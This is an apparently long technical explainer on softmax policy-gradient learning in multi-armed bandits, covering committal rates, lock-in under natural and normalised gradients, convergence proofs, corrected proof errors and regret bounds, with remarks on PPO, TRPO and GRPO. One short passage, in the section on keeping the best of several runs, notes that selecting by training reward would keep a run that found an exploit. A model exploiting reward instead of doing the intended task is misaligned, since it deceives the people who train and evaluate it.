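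With many arms, the learner can also miss the best arm while switching among several inferior ones. The first part of Theorem 3 covers this case. Suppose there are K arms and every inferior arm gives a reward of at least r_min. Each draw of an inferior arm then adds at least ηr_min to one of the K − 1 inferior logits, while the best arm's logit does not change. Because the exponential function is convex, the best arm keeps the most probability when these increases are spread evenly, and even then the average inferior logit rises by at least ηr_min/(K − 1) per round. The best arm's probability therefore falls exponentially whichever inferior arms are drawn, and the learner has a positive chance of never drawing the best arm.

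In a larger example, ten arms start with equal probability, the best pays 1, the other nine pay 0.5, and the step is again 1. If the first draw hits an inferior arm, that arm's logit jumps by 0.5/0.1 = 5 and its probability rises from 10% to 94%. It then has an 86% chance of being the only arm the learner ever draws. The learner therefore has a 78% chance of drawing an inferior arm in round one and never drawing any other arm. The general bound from the proof is only 12% here because it replaces each division by π(a) with division by one, which understates the first-round jump.

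### The normalised gradient

The normalised gradient is the plain softmax gradient divided by its length, so every step has length η. The exact plain gradient becomes tiny when the policy is nearly certain of a poor arm, and normalising restores its size. With exact gradients, normalising again makes the shortfall shrink exponentially.

From a single draw of arm a, the plain update raises that arm's logit in proportion to (1 − π(a))r(a) and lowers the logit of every other arm b in proportion to π(b)r(a). The length of this update vector is at most √2(1 − π(a))r(a). Dividing the update by its length therefore makes the sampled logit rise by at least η/√2, so the factor 1 − π(a) no longer slows the update near certainty. The committal rate is infinite, and Mei and colleagues prove that the policy can lock in on any arm with positive probability.

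The reward r(a) also cancels. As long as rewards are positive, a reward of 0.01 and a reward of 1 produce the same step, so this learner gets no information from the rewards. If the policy starts uniform, each arm is equally likely to come to dominate it, regardless of the arm's reward.

The same cancellation biases the average update. In a two-armed bandit, the exact normalised gradient always raises the better arm's logit by η/√2. The single-draw version changes it by (π(better) − π(worse))η/√2 on average, which is negative when the better arm is less likely. If the policy chooses the better arm 30% of the time, that arm's logit falls by about 0.28η per round on average. The natural gradient does not have this bias, and its average update points in the right direction, but it still locks in.

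### Why a rate of at most 1 is not enough

A low committal rate rules out one way of failing, but it doesn't guarantee that a rule finds the best arm. Mei and colleagues give two counterexamples. The first, which they call staying, never changes the logits, so its rate is 0 on every arm and the policy remains where it started. The second, wandering, is the natural gradient with a baseline higher than every reward. Each draw lowers the probability of the arm drawn. The rate is again 0 on every arm, but the policy can't settle on the best arm because it lowers that arm's probability each time it draws it.

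A committal rate of exactly 1 also doesn't settle whether a rule can lock in, because the rate records only the power of t and drops logarithmic factors. Suppose a rule leaves the other arms a total probability of 1/((t+2)·ln²(t+2)) along a streak. Its committal rate is 1, yet these probabilities have a finite sum, and the learner has about a 32% chance of drawing the same arm forever. When the rate is 1, we therefore have to check whether the sum is finite. For the plain softmax gradient, whose rate is also 1, the sum is infinite because the other arms' probability falls no faster than 1/t, as Mei, Zhong and colleagues (2024) later proved for noisy rewards in *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits*.

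Under a conjecture in the 2021 paper, rules with the same committal rate on the best arm and on some inferior arm reach the best arm at a polynomial speed if and only if that rate is above 0 and at most 1. But a rule that commits, at the speed in the example above, to whichever arm it keeps drawing meets this condition and can still lock in. The conjecture is therefore false as worded, though a version that excludes such borderline cases might hold.

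### Speed against certainty

The natural and normalised gradients are the fast rules when gradients are exact, but they are unsafe when the learner sees one draw at a time. Mei and colleagues prove that this trade-off holds generally for a class of rules they call optimality-smart. A rule is optimality-smart if drawing the best arm in all of the first t rounds leaves that arm at least as probable as any other sequence of t draws would. They show that the plain, natural and normalised gradients all belong to this class.

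The first step links convergence speed to the committal rate on the best arm. The shortfall in expected reward is at least the gap times the total probability of the inferior arms, so if the shortfall falls like 1/t^α, that probability must fall at least as fast. Under an optimality-smart rule, it also falls at least that fast when only the best arm is drawn, so the rule's committal rate on the best arm is at least α.

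We also assume that the rule has the same committal rate on the best arm and on at least one inferior arm, which is natural for a rule with no advance information about which arm is which. If the rule has any chance of converging to the best arm faster than 1/t, with α above 1, its committal rate on that inferior arm is also above 1, so it can lock in there. The rule therefore cannot both be certain to find the best arm and have a chance of converging faster than 1/t. A rule that stays put or keeps wandering does neither.

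The exception requires the committal rate to differ between arms. Mei and colleagues achieve this with an "oracle baseline" set between the two highest rewards, the same baseline that Chung and colleagues used. The committal rate is then infinite on the best arm and 0 on the others, so the natural gradient is certain to succeed and exponentially fast. But setting this baseline requires knowing the rewards in advance.

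Another rule in the comparison, Denisov and Walton's SAMBA, adjusts the probabilities directly, without logits. It is certain to converge to the best arm at a rate of 1/t if its step size is below the gap divided by the second-best reward. For rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0, that limit is about 0.43. SAMBA therefore also needs advance information, but only enough to set a safe step size.

| Update rule, one draw per round | Rate on best arm | Rate on inferior arms | Long-run behaviour |
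|---|---|---|---|
| Plain softmax gradient | 1 | 1 | Finds the best arm, at a speed of 1/t |
| SAMBA with a small enough step | 1 | 1 | Finds the best arm, at a speed of 1/t |
| Natural gradient, no baseline | ∞ | ∞ | Can lock in |
| Normalised gradient, no baseline | ∞ | ∞ | Can lock in |
| Natural gradient, oracle baseline | ∞ | 0 | Finds the best arm exponentially fast |
| Natural gradient, baseline above all rewards | 0 | 0 | Wanders |
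| No update | 0 | 0 | Stays at the starting policy |

The theorem depends on the optimality-smart condition more than it seems to. Consider a learner that keeps all arms equally likely until it has drawn each of them once, and then raises the logit of the arm that gave the highest reward by a fixed amount every round. With ten arms, the first phase takes about 29 draws on average. The learner samples on-policy, has no oracle, is certain to find the best arm and converges exponentially fast. The theorem doesn't apply to it because it isn't optimality-smart. Drawing only the best arm would leave the policy uniform forever, so a sequence that includes every arm does better. Mei and colleagues leave open whether any on-policy strategy can combine certainty with speed, and this one does when rewards are noiseless. The trade-off between the two therefore applies to rules that reinforce what they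 have just drawn, and a learner that remembers and compares rewards can avoid it.

With noisy rewards, remembering one reward per arm is no longer enough. Regret must then grow at least logarithmically with the number of rounds, by a classical lower bound, so the average shortfall cannot shrink faster than 1/t. That bound comes from the difficulty of estimating rewards, whereas the trade-off in the 2021 paper appears even when a single draw reveals an arm's value exactly.

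### Positive rewards, no noise and no baseline

The two failure theorems depend on every reward being positive. Subtracting 2 from every reward doesn't change which arm is best, but each draw then lowers the probability of the arm drawn, so the natural gradient keeps shifting probability between arms instead of locking in. The failure therefore comes from combining the natural gradient with a baseline that is too low, and using no baseline with positive rewards is one case of this. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* shows that subtracting the policy's true expected reward lowers the committal rate from infinity to 1.

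Lock-in also depends on the step size. *Small steps no more* describes the natural and normalised gradients as too aggressive when the learning rate is constant. If the natural gradient's step shrinks like c/t, t draws of arm a raise its logit by about c·r(a)·ln t, and the committal rate drops from infinity to c·r(a). A small enough c brings the rate to 1 or less on every arm. This is the same boundary as in the reward-inaction rule, where C times the worse arm's success rate had to be at most 1.

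Mei and colleagues call the noiseless rewards a significant limitation and do not settle which conclusions hold with noise. The lock-in result still holds if every reward the learner could receive is above some positive floor m, because each draw then raises the sampled logit by at least ηm, which is all the streak argument needs. The positive results are more sensitive to noise. With an oracle baseline of 0.85, a single reward of 0.5 from the best arm lowers that arm's logit, and the proof assumes this never happens.

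The results also hold for any fixed number of draws per update and extend to tasks with many states. In those tasks, the streak consists of following one fixed policy in every state, and the committal rate is that of the slowest state.

### Whether PPO and TRPO inherit the failure

Trust region policy optimization (TRPO, 2015) and proximal policy optimization (PPO, 2017) are widely used algorithms that limit how far each update can move the policy. Practitioners have long observed that the same algorithm can give very different results with different random seeds, the numbers that fix a run's random choices. Mei and colleagues attribute this to the natural gradient, on which they say both algorithms are based. The natural gradient is fast with exact gradients, so they infer from the trade-off theorem that both algorithms must sometimes miss the best policy. They call the need to try several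 seeds "an unavoidable consequence" of using these algorithms.

It is plausible that PPO and TRPO can also lock in permanently, but the theorem does not establish this. The paper never computes a committal rate for either, and both normally subtract an estimate of the policy's expected reward, which the failing rules do not. How an imperfect estimate affects the committal rate is an open problem. The paper also lists proximal updates, which PPO is named after, among the techniques whose behaviour with sampled gradients is not yet understood.

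PPO is also less like the natural gradient than its origins suggest. Its first gradient step on each batch is the plain policy gradient, which shrinks near certainty. But PPO's limit on updates gives little protection against commitment. It stops rewarding increases in an arm's probability once the ratio of new to old probability passes a threshold, often 1.2. An arm at 99% can grow by a factor of at most about 1.01, so the threshold never stops a nearly certain policy from becoming more certain. Many runs also use the Adam optimiser, which rescales each step by the recent size of the gradients and so undoes some of the shrinking, much as normalising does.

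Later theory gives positive results for some versions. *PPO-Clip Attains Global Optimality* (2023) gives the first convergence result for PPO with this limit, which practitioners call clipping. It covers discrete actions, and its error analysis typically needs very wide neural networks. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) studies variants with a penalty for moving away from a reference policy. With high probability, the penalty keeps the policy close to its target and the probability ratios within constant bounds, so clipping never becomes active. The clipped variant therefore has the same global-optimality guarantee as the unclipped one, but the proof shows no added benefit from clipping. A guarantee that holds with high probability still allows some failures, so neither result refutes the hypothesis for PPO in general, but they do show that using PPO isn't enough to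 establish it.

The failure proof does not cover GRPO, because GRPO's committal rate is 0. The advantages in a group sum to zero, so a group whose samples are all the same arm leaves a bandit policy unchanged. A rule that never updates also has a committal rate of 0, so a rate of 0 does not guarantee that GRPO avoids lock-in.

Differences between seeds are weak evidence for permanent lock-in, because finite-horizon lock-in can also leave some runs on the inferior arm when training ends while others have found the better one. Distinguishing the two would require much longer runs.

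### Keeping the best of several runs

If a fast rule sometimes fails and otherwise converges quickly, one remedy is to run it several times and keep the best result. When each independent run succeeds with probability p, all n runs fail with probability (1 − p)^n. To push this below δ, the learner needs

$$n = \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\ln\!\big(1/(1-p)\big)}$$

Mei and colleagues use this to prove a result for both the natural and the normalised gradient: if the algorithm is run a number of times proportional to ln(1/δ), then with probability at least 1 − δ the best run converges to the best arm exponentially fast. They consider a small chance of failure acceptable because the plain gradient, though certain to succeed eventually, can take extremely long.

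In the ten-arm example, drawing the best arm first raises its logit by 10 and makes it almost certain that the run will settle on that arm, so p is just under 10% or higher. Therefore 44 runs are enough for a 99% chance of at least one success, and 88 are enough for 99.99%. The proof's lower bound on p is only about 2 × 10⁻¹¹, which would require about 190 billion runs for the same 99% chance. The theorem shows how slowly the number of runs grows as δ shrinks, but its constants are useless for planning how many to do.

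Repeating the training run is a practical remedy only if p, the better arm's starting probability, is not tiny. If p is 0.1% and a run succeeds only by drawing the better arm first, it takes about 4,600 runs to have a 99% chance that at least one succeeds. Repeated training runs of a language model usually start from the same model, so a behaviour that is rare in one run's early samples is rare in the early samples of every run.

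Someone also has to choose the best run, and the obvious measure is training reward. If one run out of many has found an exploit that earns more reward than doing the task as intended, choosing by training reward keeps that run and discards the others.

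## Why the plain softmax gradient always leaves the worse arm eventually

In a bandit with bounded rewards and no ties, the plain softmax gradient converges to the best arm with probability one at any constant learning rate, whereas the natural gradient without a baseline can lock in permanently on a worse arm. The difference comes from the factor 1 − π(a) in the plain gradient's update, which makes the steps smaller as the probability of arm a approaches 1.

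### A streak on one arm

Suppose that there are two arms and that the learner draws only the worse one, which always pays r > 0. Let u be the probability of the better arm. Each draw raises the worse arm's logit by ηur and lowers the better arm's logit by the same amount, so the difference between them grows by 2ηur. The odds of the worse arm, z = (1 − u)/u, are e to the power of that difference. Each draw therefore changes the odds as follows:

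$$z_{t+1} = z_t\, e^{2\eta r u_t}$$

When u is small, the exponential is about 1 + 2ηru and zu = 1 − u is almost 1, so each round adds about 2ηr to the odds. The odds therefore grow linearly instead of exponentially, and u falls like 1/(2ηrt).

An exact bound takes one more step. Because the exponential function is convex, e^(2ηru) − 1 is at most u(e^(2ηr) − 1) for any u between 0 and 1. The odds therefore rise by at most e^(2ηr) − 1 per round, and since 1/u = 1 + z,

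$$\frac{1}{u_t} \;\le\; \frac{1}{u_1} + (t-1)\left(e^{2\eta r}-1\right)$$

So u_t is at least c/t for some constant c > 0. These probabilities sum to infinity, so the chance of drawing the worse arm forever is zero.

For example, if the worse arm pays 0.5, η is 1, and both arms start at 50%, the odds of the worse arm rise from 1 to 1.65, 2.40, 3.23 and 4.09 over the first four draws, and each later draw adds almost exactly 1. After 100 draws of the worse arm, the better arm still has a probability of about 1%. Under the natural gradient without a baseline, its probability would be less than 10⁻²¹. A larger learning rate makes the constant in front of 1/t smaller, but the sum of the better arm's probabilities is still infinite.

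Only positive rewards can sustain a streak, because a reward of zero leaves the policy unchanged and a negative reward makes the other arm more likely. If rewards are noisy, the bound holds with r replaced by the largest possible reward. It also holds for more than two arms if u is the total probability of the arms outside the streak, because each of their logits falls by at most ηur per draw.

A streak that starts in a later round also has no chance of lasting forever. So with probability one, the learner never ends up drawing only one arm forever. This doesn't yet prove that the learner finds the best arm, because it could keep switching between arms without settling on the best one.

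### Small learning rates

Mei and colleagues proved in 2021 that the plain gradient converges to the best arm in probability when rewards are noiseless. This means that in any late enough round, only a small share of runs are far from the best arm, but every run could still occasionally stray again. Convergence with probability one is a stronger guarantee, under which each run eventually settles on the best arm for good.

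Mei and colleagues proved this stronger kind of convergence for noisy rewards and a constant learning rate in *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits*, which they published in 2023 and corrected in 2024. Their learning rate is

$$\eta = \frac{\Delta^2}{40\,K^{3/2}\,R_{\max}^3}$$

where K is the number of arms, R_max is the largest possible magnitude of a reward and Δ is the smallest difference between any two mean rewards. With mean rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0 and R_max = 1, this is about 0.0004.

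Earlier proofs for noisy gradients mostly needed a learning rate η that shrinks over time. On average, an update increases the expected reward by about η times the squared length of the true gradient, but its random part can reduce this gain by up to η² times a noise term. The true gradient vanishes as the policy nears certainty, so if the noise term did not vanish too, the possible loss would exceed the gain at any constant learning rate.

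Mei and colleagues show that the noise fades out as the policy nears certainty. The curvature of the expected reward as a function of the logits is at most three times the gradient's length, and the average squared length of the sampled updates is at most a constant times the gradient's length, so both shrink with the gradient. The expected reward lost to noise is proportional to the product of these two quantities. It therefore shrinks as fast as the expected gain from following the gradient, and a small enough constant learning rate keeps the gain larger.

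The expected reward therefore rises on average in every round. Since it can't rise forever, it converges, and the policy approaches certainty about some arm i. To show that i is the best arm, Mei and colleagues look at the average change in each arm's logit, which is

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{change in } \theta(a)] = \eta\,\pi(a)\,\big(r(a) - v\big)$$

where v is the policy's expected reward. If i were inferior, v would approach r(i), and every arm better than i would then pay more than v, so its logit would drift upward. Mei and colleagues prove that the logits of these better arms would stay above some finite level and that the logit of i would stay below one. The probability of i could then never approach 1, which is a contradiction.

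The proof has to limit how far accumulated noise can carry a logit, because the upward drift alone is not enough. For example, a walk that goes up or down by 1 with equal chance does not fall on average, yet it eventually drops below any given level. The 2024 correction added a concentration inequality to limit the noise, after other researchers found a mistake in the convergence proof.

The result also holds with a bounded baseline, which changes only the constants. In theory, a baseline helps by reducing the range of the advantages, but in a simulation with ten arms, subtracting the average past reward slowed learning when the best arm started with a probability of only 2% or 3%. The learner mostly drew an inferior arm, so the baseline came close to that arm's reward. The rare draws of the best arm then had a small advantage and raised the best arm's logit less than they would have without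 a baseline.

### Any constant learning rate

At larger learning rates, the expected reward can fall on average from one round to the next, so it isn't obvious that the policy converges. *Small steps no more* proves that it still converges to the best arm for any constant learning rate. The proof is based on which arms the learner draws infinitely often and what this implies about their logits, not on how the expected reward changes.

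It begins with the arms that the learner draws only finitely often. By the extended Borel–Cantelli lemma, the probabilities of such an arm have a finite sum. The arm's logit moves by at most ηR_max in a round when the learner draws it and by at most ηR_max·π(a) in any other round. Its total movement is therefore at most

$$\eta R_{\max}\left(N(a) + \sum_{t}\pi_t(a)\right)$$

where N(a) is the number of times the learner draws the arm. Both terms are finite, so the logit stays within finite bounds. If η and R_max are both 1, the learner draws the arm five times and its probabilities add up to 4, the logit can never move more than 9 from where it started.

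The next step is to show that the learner draws at least two arms infinitely often. Since there are finitely many arms, it must draw some arm i infinitely often. Suppose it draws every other arm only finitely often. The logits of those arms then stay bounded. Each draw of i changes its logit by at most ηR_max(1 − π(i)), where 1 − π(i) is the total probability of the other arms. This probability has a finite sum over all rounds, and the finitely many draws of other arms change the logit of i by only a finite amount, so that logit stays bounded too. But if all logits are bounded, every arm's probability stays above some positive constant. The learner then draws every arm infinitely often, which contradicts the assumption.

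The same proof fails for the natural gradient without a baseline. Its steps do not shrink as the policy becomes nearly deterministic, so the logit of arm i can grow without limit.

### Drift and noise with two arms

With two arms, the better arm's logit rises on average by ηΔπ(1 − π) per round, where π is that arm's probability and Δ is the gap. The total upward drift is ηΔS, where S is the sum of π(1 − π) over all rounds so far. The size of a random step also depends on π(1 − π), and the accumulated noise is on the order of ηR_max√S, up to a logarithmic factor.

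The drift therefore exceeds the noise by a factor of about (Δ/R_max)√S. With a gap of 0.1 and R_max = 1, the drift is about equal to the noise when S is 100 and ten times the noise when S is 10,000. The learning rate cancels out of this comparison, which helps explain why the theorem holds without an upper limit on the learning rate. The learning rate still affects how quickly S grows, because a policy that is nearly certain of either arm adds almost nothing to S.

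S grows without limit. If S were finite, the total drift and the total noise would both be finite, so both logits would stay bounded. π(1 − π) would then stay above some positive constant, which would make S infinite, a contradiction. The drift therefore dominates the noise, the better arm's logit goes to infinity, the worse arm's goes to minus infinity, and the better arm's probability approaches 1.

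### More than two arms

With more than two arms, an inferior arm's logit can rise on average, because its reward may be higher than the policy's current expected reward. In the bandit with rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0, the middle arm's logit rises on average whenever the policy is likely enough to choose the worst arm. The proof handles this in two parts.

The first part of the proof shows that the learner draws the best arm infinitely often. Suppose it doesn't. Then it draws at least two inferior arms infinitely often. Let L be the one with the lowest reward. The other arms that the learner keeps drawing have higher rewards, so L's reward eventually falls below the policy's expected reward. L's logit then drifts downward and stays below some finite level, while the best arm's logit stays bounded because the learner draws that arm only finitely often. The probability of L is therefore at most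 a constant multiple of the best arm's probability. This is a contradiction, because L's probabilities have an infinite sum over time and the best arm's have a finite one.

The published argument has a gap where it claims that L's mean reward is "eventually" below the expected reward. There may be even worse arms that the learner draws only finitely often, and the proof needs their probabilities to become negligible. It relies on a lemma showing that the ratio of the probability of an arm drawn infinitely often to that of an arm drawn finitely often is unbounded. The proof treats this ratio as if it went to infinity, but an unbounded ratio can keep returning to small values. The theorem still holds because the probabilities of the finitely drawn arms have a finite sum over time. These arms can therefore raise the logit of L by only a finite amount in total, so it remains bounded above.

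The second part removes the inferior arms one at a time, starting from the bottom. In the three-arm bandit, suppose the learner draws all three arms infinitely often. The worst arm always pays less than the expected reward, and its logit goes to minus infinity, while the best arm's logit stays above some finite level. The expected reward exceeds the middle arm's reward by

$$v - 0.7 = 0.3\,\pi(\text{best}) - 0.7\,\pi(\text{worst})$$

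This is positive once the best arm is more than 7/3 times as likely as the worst. From then on, the middle arm's mean reward is also below the expected reward, and its logit goes to minus infinity. The same argument works for any number of arms. Arms that the learner draws only finitely often need no separate treatment, because their probabilities have a finite sum over time and so go to zero.

The learner never stops drawing inferior arms completely. It draws at least one of them infinitely often, but at an ever lower rate.

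### What the theorem assumes

The theorem requires bounded rewards, finitely many arms, a separate logit for each arm and no ties between mean rewards. Its update has no baseline, but the theorem also covers fixed baselines, because subtracting a fixed number from every reward gives another bandit with bounded rewards. The theorem doesn't cover GRPO, where a response's advantage depends on the other responses in its group.

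The no-ties assumption applies to all arms, including inferior ones. *A Lyapunov Analysis of Softmax Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits* (Lattimore, 2026) describes the theorem as requiring only a unique best arm, but the published proof assumes more. The proof ranks the arms by reward and relies on the lowest arm under consideration having a strictly lower reward than another arm that the learner keeps drawing. If those two arms tied, there might be only noise between them and no drift.

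*Small steps no more* leaves ties open but conjectures that the algorithm works with them. Mei and colleagues give a reason to expect this in the 2023 paper. Suppose two arms tie for the highest reward of 1, a third pays 0, and their probabilities are 40%, 20% and 40%. The expected reward is 0.6, which is 0.4 below the reward of the tied arms. With η = 1, the average update raises the first arm's logit by 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 and the second's by 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08, so the more likely tied arm's lead grows. With exact gradients, this continues until one of them dominates. Mei and colleagues did not extend the argument to sampled updates.

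For language models, the least realistic assumption is that each arm has its own logit. The proof requires an unlikely arm's logit to move very little when the learner draws a different arm. In a network with shared weights, a response type that the model almost never samples could keep losing probability quickly, so the proof no longer guarantees that it returns. Assuming finitely many arms is less of a problem, because a model with a length limit has a finite, though enormous, number of possible responses.

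### An error in the 2023 regret proof

The 2023 paper also includes a theorem that the expected shortfall in reward falls like C/t, which would make regret grow only logarithmically with the number of rounds. Baudry, Johnson and colleagues found an error in its proof in *Does Stochastic Gradient really succeed for Bandits?* (2025).

Let δ_t be the shortfall in round t and p_t the probability of the best arm. The proof starts from a bound on the average improvement in one round:

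$$\delta_t - \mathbb{E}_t[\delta_{t+1}] \ge \frac{\eta}{2}\, p_t^2\, \delta_t^2$$

It then replaces p_t with c, the best arm's lowest probability during the run, and averages over runs. To split the average of c²δ_t² into a product of two averages, it treats c and δ_t as independent. But c and δ_t come from the same run, and a run in which the best arm became very unlikely tends to have a large shortfall.

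Suppose that half of the runs have c = 0.5 and a shortfall δ of 0.1, and the other half have c = 0.1 and a shortfall of 0.5. The average of c²δ² is 0.0025, but the product of the separate averages of c² and δ² is 0.13 × 0.13 = 0.0169. The guaranteed improvement in the proof would then be almost seven times too large.

Baudry and colleagues repair the step by keeping p_t and applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. For rewards between −1 and 1 and the same small learning rates, this gives

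$$\text{regret after } T \text{ rounds} \;\le\; \sup_{t\le T}\, \mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{1}{p_t^2}\right]\cdot\frac{2\ln T}{\eta} + 1$$

The new factor is hard to control because rare bad runs can dominate it. If the best arm has probability 1/T in one run out of T, these runs alone add T² × 1/T = T to the average. The bound is then worse than the trivial one, which assumes the learner never draws the best arm.

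For two arms, Baudry and colleagues show that this does not happen. Let x_t = (1 − p_t)/p_t be the odds against the better arm. Then

$$\frac{1}{p_t^2} = 1 + 2x_t + x_t^2$$

At these learning rates, both x_t and x_t² fall on average from round to round. If each arm starts at 50%, both start at 1, so the average of 1/p_t² never exceeds 4, and regret is at most 8 ln(T)/η + 1.

Baudry and colleagues could not extend this repair to more than two arms. Lattimore calls the error a small issue and expects the corrected argument to still give regret no larger than a power of the logarithm. Lattimore also proves a bound of this kind by a different method, which allows any number of arms and several best arms but requires learning rates that are small compared with the square of the smallest gap. The method comes from *A Diffusion Analysis of Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits* (2026), Lattimore's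 study of the same algorithm in continuous time. *Convergence and Regret of the Policy Gradient for Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) relaxes the conditions on the learning rate and uses a single proof for two or more arms.

The error affects only the claims about speed. Neither the 2023 convergence theorem nor *Small steps no more* depends on this step.

### No bound on the time to escape

The theorem for arbitrary learning rates does not bound how long a run can stay on an inferior arm. *Small steps no more* proves that the average shortfall falls like ln(T)/T, but only after a round τ from which the best arm always has a probability of at least one half. A run reaches such a round with probability one, but the theorem does not bound τ.

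The paper's simulations show that the policy can take a very long time to leave a worse arm. They use four arms with mean rewards of 0.2, 0.05, −0.1 and −0.4, with ten runs of a million rounds at each learning rate. The rewards have Gaussian noise, so they are not strictly bounded, but values outside the range from −1 to 1 are extremely rare. All runs with learning rates of 1 and 10 converged quickly. One of the ten runs with a learning rate of 100 and three of the ten with a learning rate of 1,000 were still far from the best arm at the end. Another run at 100 made almost no progress for a long time and then recovered, as the theorem predicts.

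Baudry and colleagues construct a different learner to show that certain convergence to the best arm doesn't guarantee low regret over a finite run. It tries each arm once, then picks the arm with the best average so far, except that in round t it picks an arm at random with probability 1/(t ln t). These probabilities have an infinite sum, so the learner is certain to converge to the best arm. But the chance that it makes no random pick in T rounds falls only like 1/ln T. When that happens, and its first draw of the best arm gave no reward while another arm's did, it spends all of those rounds on an inferior arm. Its regret therefore grows at least like T/ln T, which is almost as fast as that of a learner that never finds the best arm.

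## How long the plain softmax gradient can stay on the worse arm

The plain softmax gradient is certain to leave an inferior arm eventually, but it can stay there for a long time, either because that arm keeps giving rewards or because the better arm happened to give low rewards on its first few draws. In both cases, the delay depends mainly on the learning rate. Even a learner with exact gradients and no bad luck can be slow.

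### An unbroken streak on one arm

Take two arms, and suppose that the worse one always pays r > 0 and that the learner has drawn nothing else so far. By the earlier calculation, the better arm's probability in round t is then about 1/(2ηrt). The chance that the streak lasts from round t₀ to round T is the product of the factors 1 − 1/(2ηrt). The logarithm of this product is about minus the sum of 1/(2ηrt), and the sum of 1/t from t₀ to T is about ln(T/t₀). Therefore

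$$P(\text{streak lasts from } t_0 \text{ to } T) \approx \left(\frac{t_0}{T}\right)^{1/(2\eta r)}$$

This is our own approximation, not a published result. It needs t₀ to be large enough that the starting odds no longer matter.

A streak that has already lasted 100 rounds has a 40% chance of lasting until round 1,000,000 if ηr is 5 (exponent 0.1), but only a 0.01% chance if ηr is 0.5 (exponent 1). If the policy starts with equal probabilities, multiplying the exact factors gives a chance of drawing only the worse arm for a million rounds of about 16% when ηr is 5 and less than one in a million when ηr is 0.5.

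A streak on the worse arm can end without the policy escaping that arm. When the better arm is rare, drawing it once and receiving reward R divides the odds against it by about e^(2ηR). If ηR is 10, this is a factor of almost 500 million, and one draw is enough to reverse the policy. If ηR is 1, the factor is about 7, so odds of 1,000 to 1 against the better arm only fall to 135 to 1. A higher learning rate therefore makes streaks longer and escapes more sudden.

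### Splitting the regret in two

Baudry and colleagues measure the cost of slow escapes through regret. They assume rewards between −1 and 1 and equal starting probabilities. With two arms, a gap of Δ and a probability p of drawing the better arm, the learner loses Δ(1 − p) per round on average. They split this loss with the identity

$$1-p = p(1-p) + (1-p)^2$$

and call the total loss from the first term post-convergence regret and the total from the second failure regret. If p is 0.99, the first term is 0.0099 and the second only 0.0001. If p is 0.01, the first term is still 0.0099 but the second is 0.98. Failure regret is therefore large only when the policy rarely draws the better arm.

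Post-convergence regret grows at most logarithmically at any constant learning rate. The better arm's logit rises by ηΔp(1 − p) per round on average, so the sum of Δp(1 − p) over all rounds equals the final expected logit divided by η. With two arms, that logit is half the logarithm of the odds p/(1 − p). The average odds grow at most linearly with time, so the average logit is at most about half of ln T. Only failure regret can therefore make total regret grow faster than logarithmically.

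### A threshold near the gap

To bound the failure regret, Baudry and colleagues follow the odds against the better arm, x = (1 − p)/p. They show that

$$\mathbb{E}_t[x_{t+1}] \le x_t - 2\eta\,(\Delta - \eta C_\eta)\,(1-p_t)^2$$

where C_η is slightly above 1 for small learning rates. If ηC_η is below Δ, then x falls on average in every round, by an amount proportional to that round's contribution to the failure regret. Since x starts at 1 and can't go below zero, the failure regret has a finite total. Adding the other part gives

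$$\text{regret after } T \text{ rounds} \le \frac{\ln(1+4\eta\Delta T)}{2\eta} + \frac{\Delta}{2\eta(\Delta-\eta C_\eta)}$$

For a gap of 0.1, the condition allows learning rates up to about 0.094. With a rate of 0.05, the bound on regret after 20,000 rounds is about 81, compared with 1,000 for a learner that always picks at random.

A simple bandit shows why the limit is so close to the gap. Suppose the better arm pays +1 with probability 55% and −1 with probability 45%, while the worse arm always pays 0. The gap is 0.1, and only draws of the better arm change the policy. When that arm is rare, a payment of +1 multiplies the odds against it by about e^(−2η) and a payment of −1 multiplies them by about e^(2η). The expected factor per draw is

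$$0.55\,e^{-2\eta} + 0.45\,e^{2\eta}$$

This is 0.995 at a learning rate of 0.05 and 1.43 at 0.5, and it passes 1 at about 0.1003. Above that rate, a typical run still improves, because good rewards are more common than bad ones. But a few runs get many bad rewards early on, and their odds against the better arm become so large that the average rises.

The threshold also depends on how noisy the rewards are. If the second and higher moments of every reward are at most s², the condition becomes ηC_η < Δ/s². Baudry and colleagues mention that this helps in online advertising, where s² is small because clicks are rare.

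### How unlucky draws bury the better arm

Baudry and colleagues use the same kind of bandit to prove that, above the threshold, regret can grow like a power of T. The best arm pays ±1 with mean Δ, and every other arm always pays 0. In the unlucky scenario, the best arm first pays −1 several times in a row. It then averages about −Δ instead of +Δ over a longer series of draws, and the +1s never outnumber the −1s. By the end, the probability of drawing the best arm is at most 1/(2T), so the learner has at least a 50% chance of never drawing it again in T rounds.

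With two arms, we can estimate how likely this is. After d more −1s than +1s, the better arm's probability is about e^(−2ηd), so it reaches 1/(2T) when d is about ln(2T)/(2η). Each extra −1 makes the series less likely than its mirror image by a factor of (1 − Δ)/(1 + Δ). Ignoring slowly changing factors, the chance of the scenario is therefore

$$T^{-\lambda/\eta}, \qquad \lambda = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+\Delta}{1-\Delta}$$

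where λ is almost equal to Δ for small gaps. A failed run loses about ΔT, so average regret grows at least roughly like T to the power of 1 − λ/η. With a gap of 0.1 and a learning rate of 0.5, this power is about 0.8.

At that rate, d is about 11 for a horizon of 20,000 rounds, and the chance that the −1s ever take the necessary lead of 11 is (45/55)¹¹, or about 11%.

At still higher learning rates, a single bad payment can keep the learner on the worse arm. Suppose the better arm pays −1 a quarter of the time and +1 otherwise, and the other arm always pays 0. With a learning rate of 14.5, a −1 on the first draw of the better arm cuts its probability from one half to about one in two million. The learner then has at least a 50% chance of not drawing it again in the next million rounds. The learning rate needed for this grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds.

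This kind of lock-in can happen even if the worse arm gives no reward. Here that arm's reward is always zero, so drawing it doesn't change the policy, and the better arm stays rare because of its own early results.

### How often runs failed

To test the theory, Baudry and colleagues ran a two-armed bandit 10,000 times at each of four learning rates. Both arms gave rewards of ±1, with means of 0.1 and 0. The table shows the percentage of runs with higher regret than picking at random.

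| | Rate 0.05 | Rate 0.1 | Rate 0.2 | Rate 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After 5,000 rounds | 0.7% | 2.3% | 7.6% | 19.9% |
| After 10,000 rounds | 0.2% | 1.0% | 5.4% | 17.6% |
| After 20,000 rounds | 0.06% | 0.5% | 3.6% | 15.5% |
| Reduction from 5,000 to 20,000 rounds | 12-fold | 4.6-fold | 2.1-fold | 1.3-fold |
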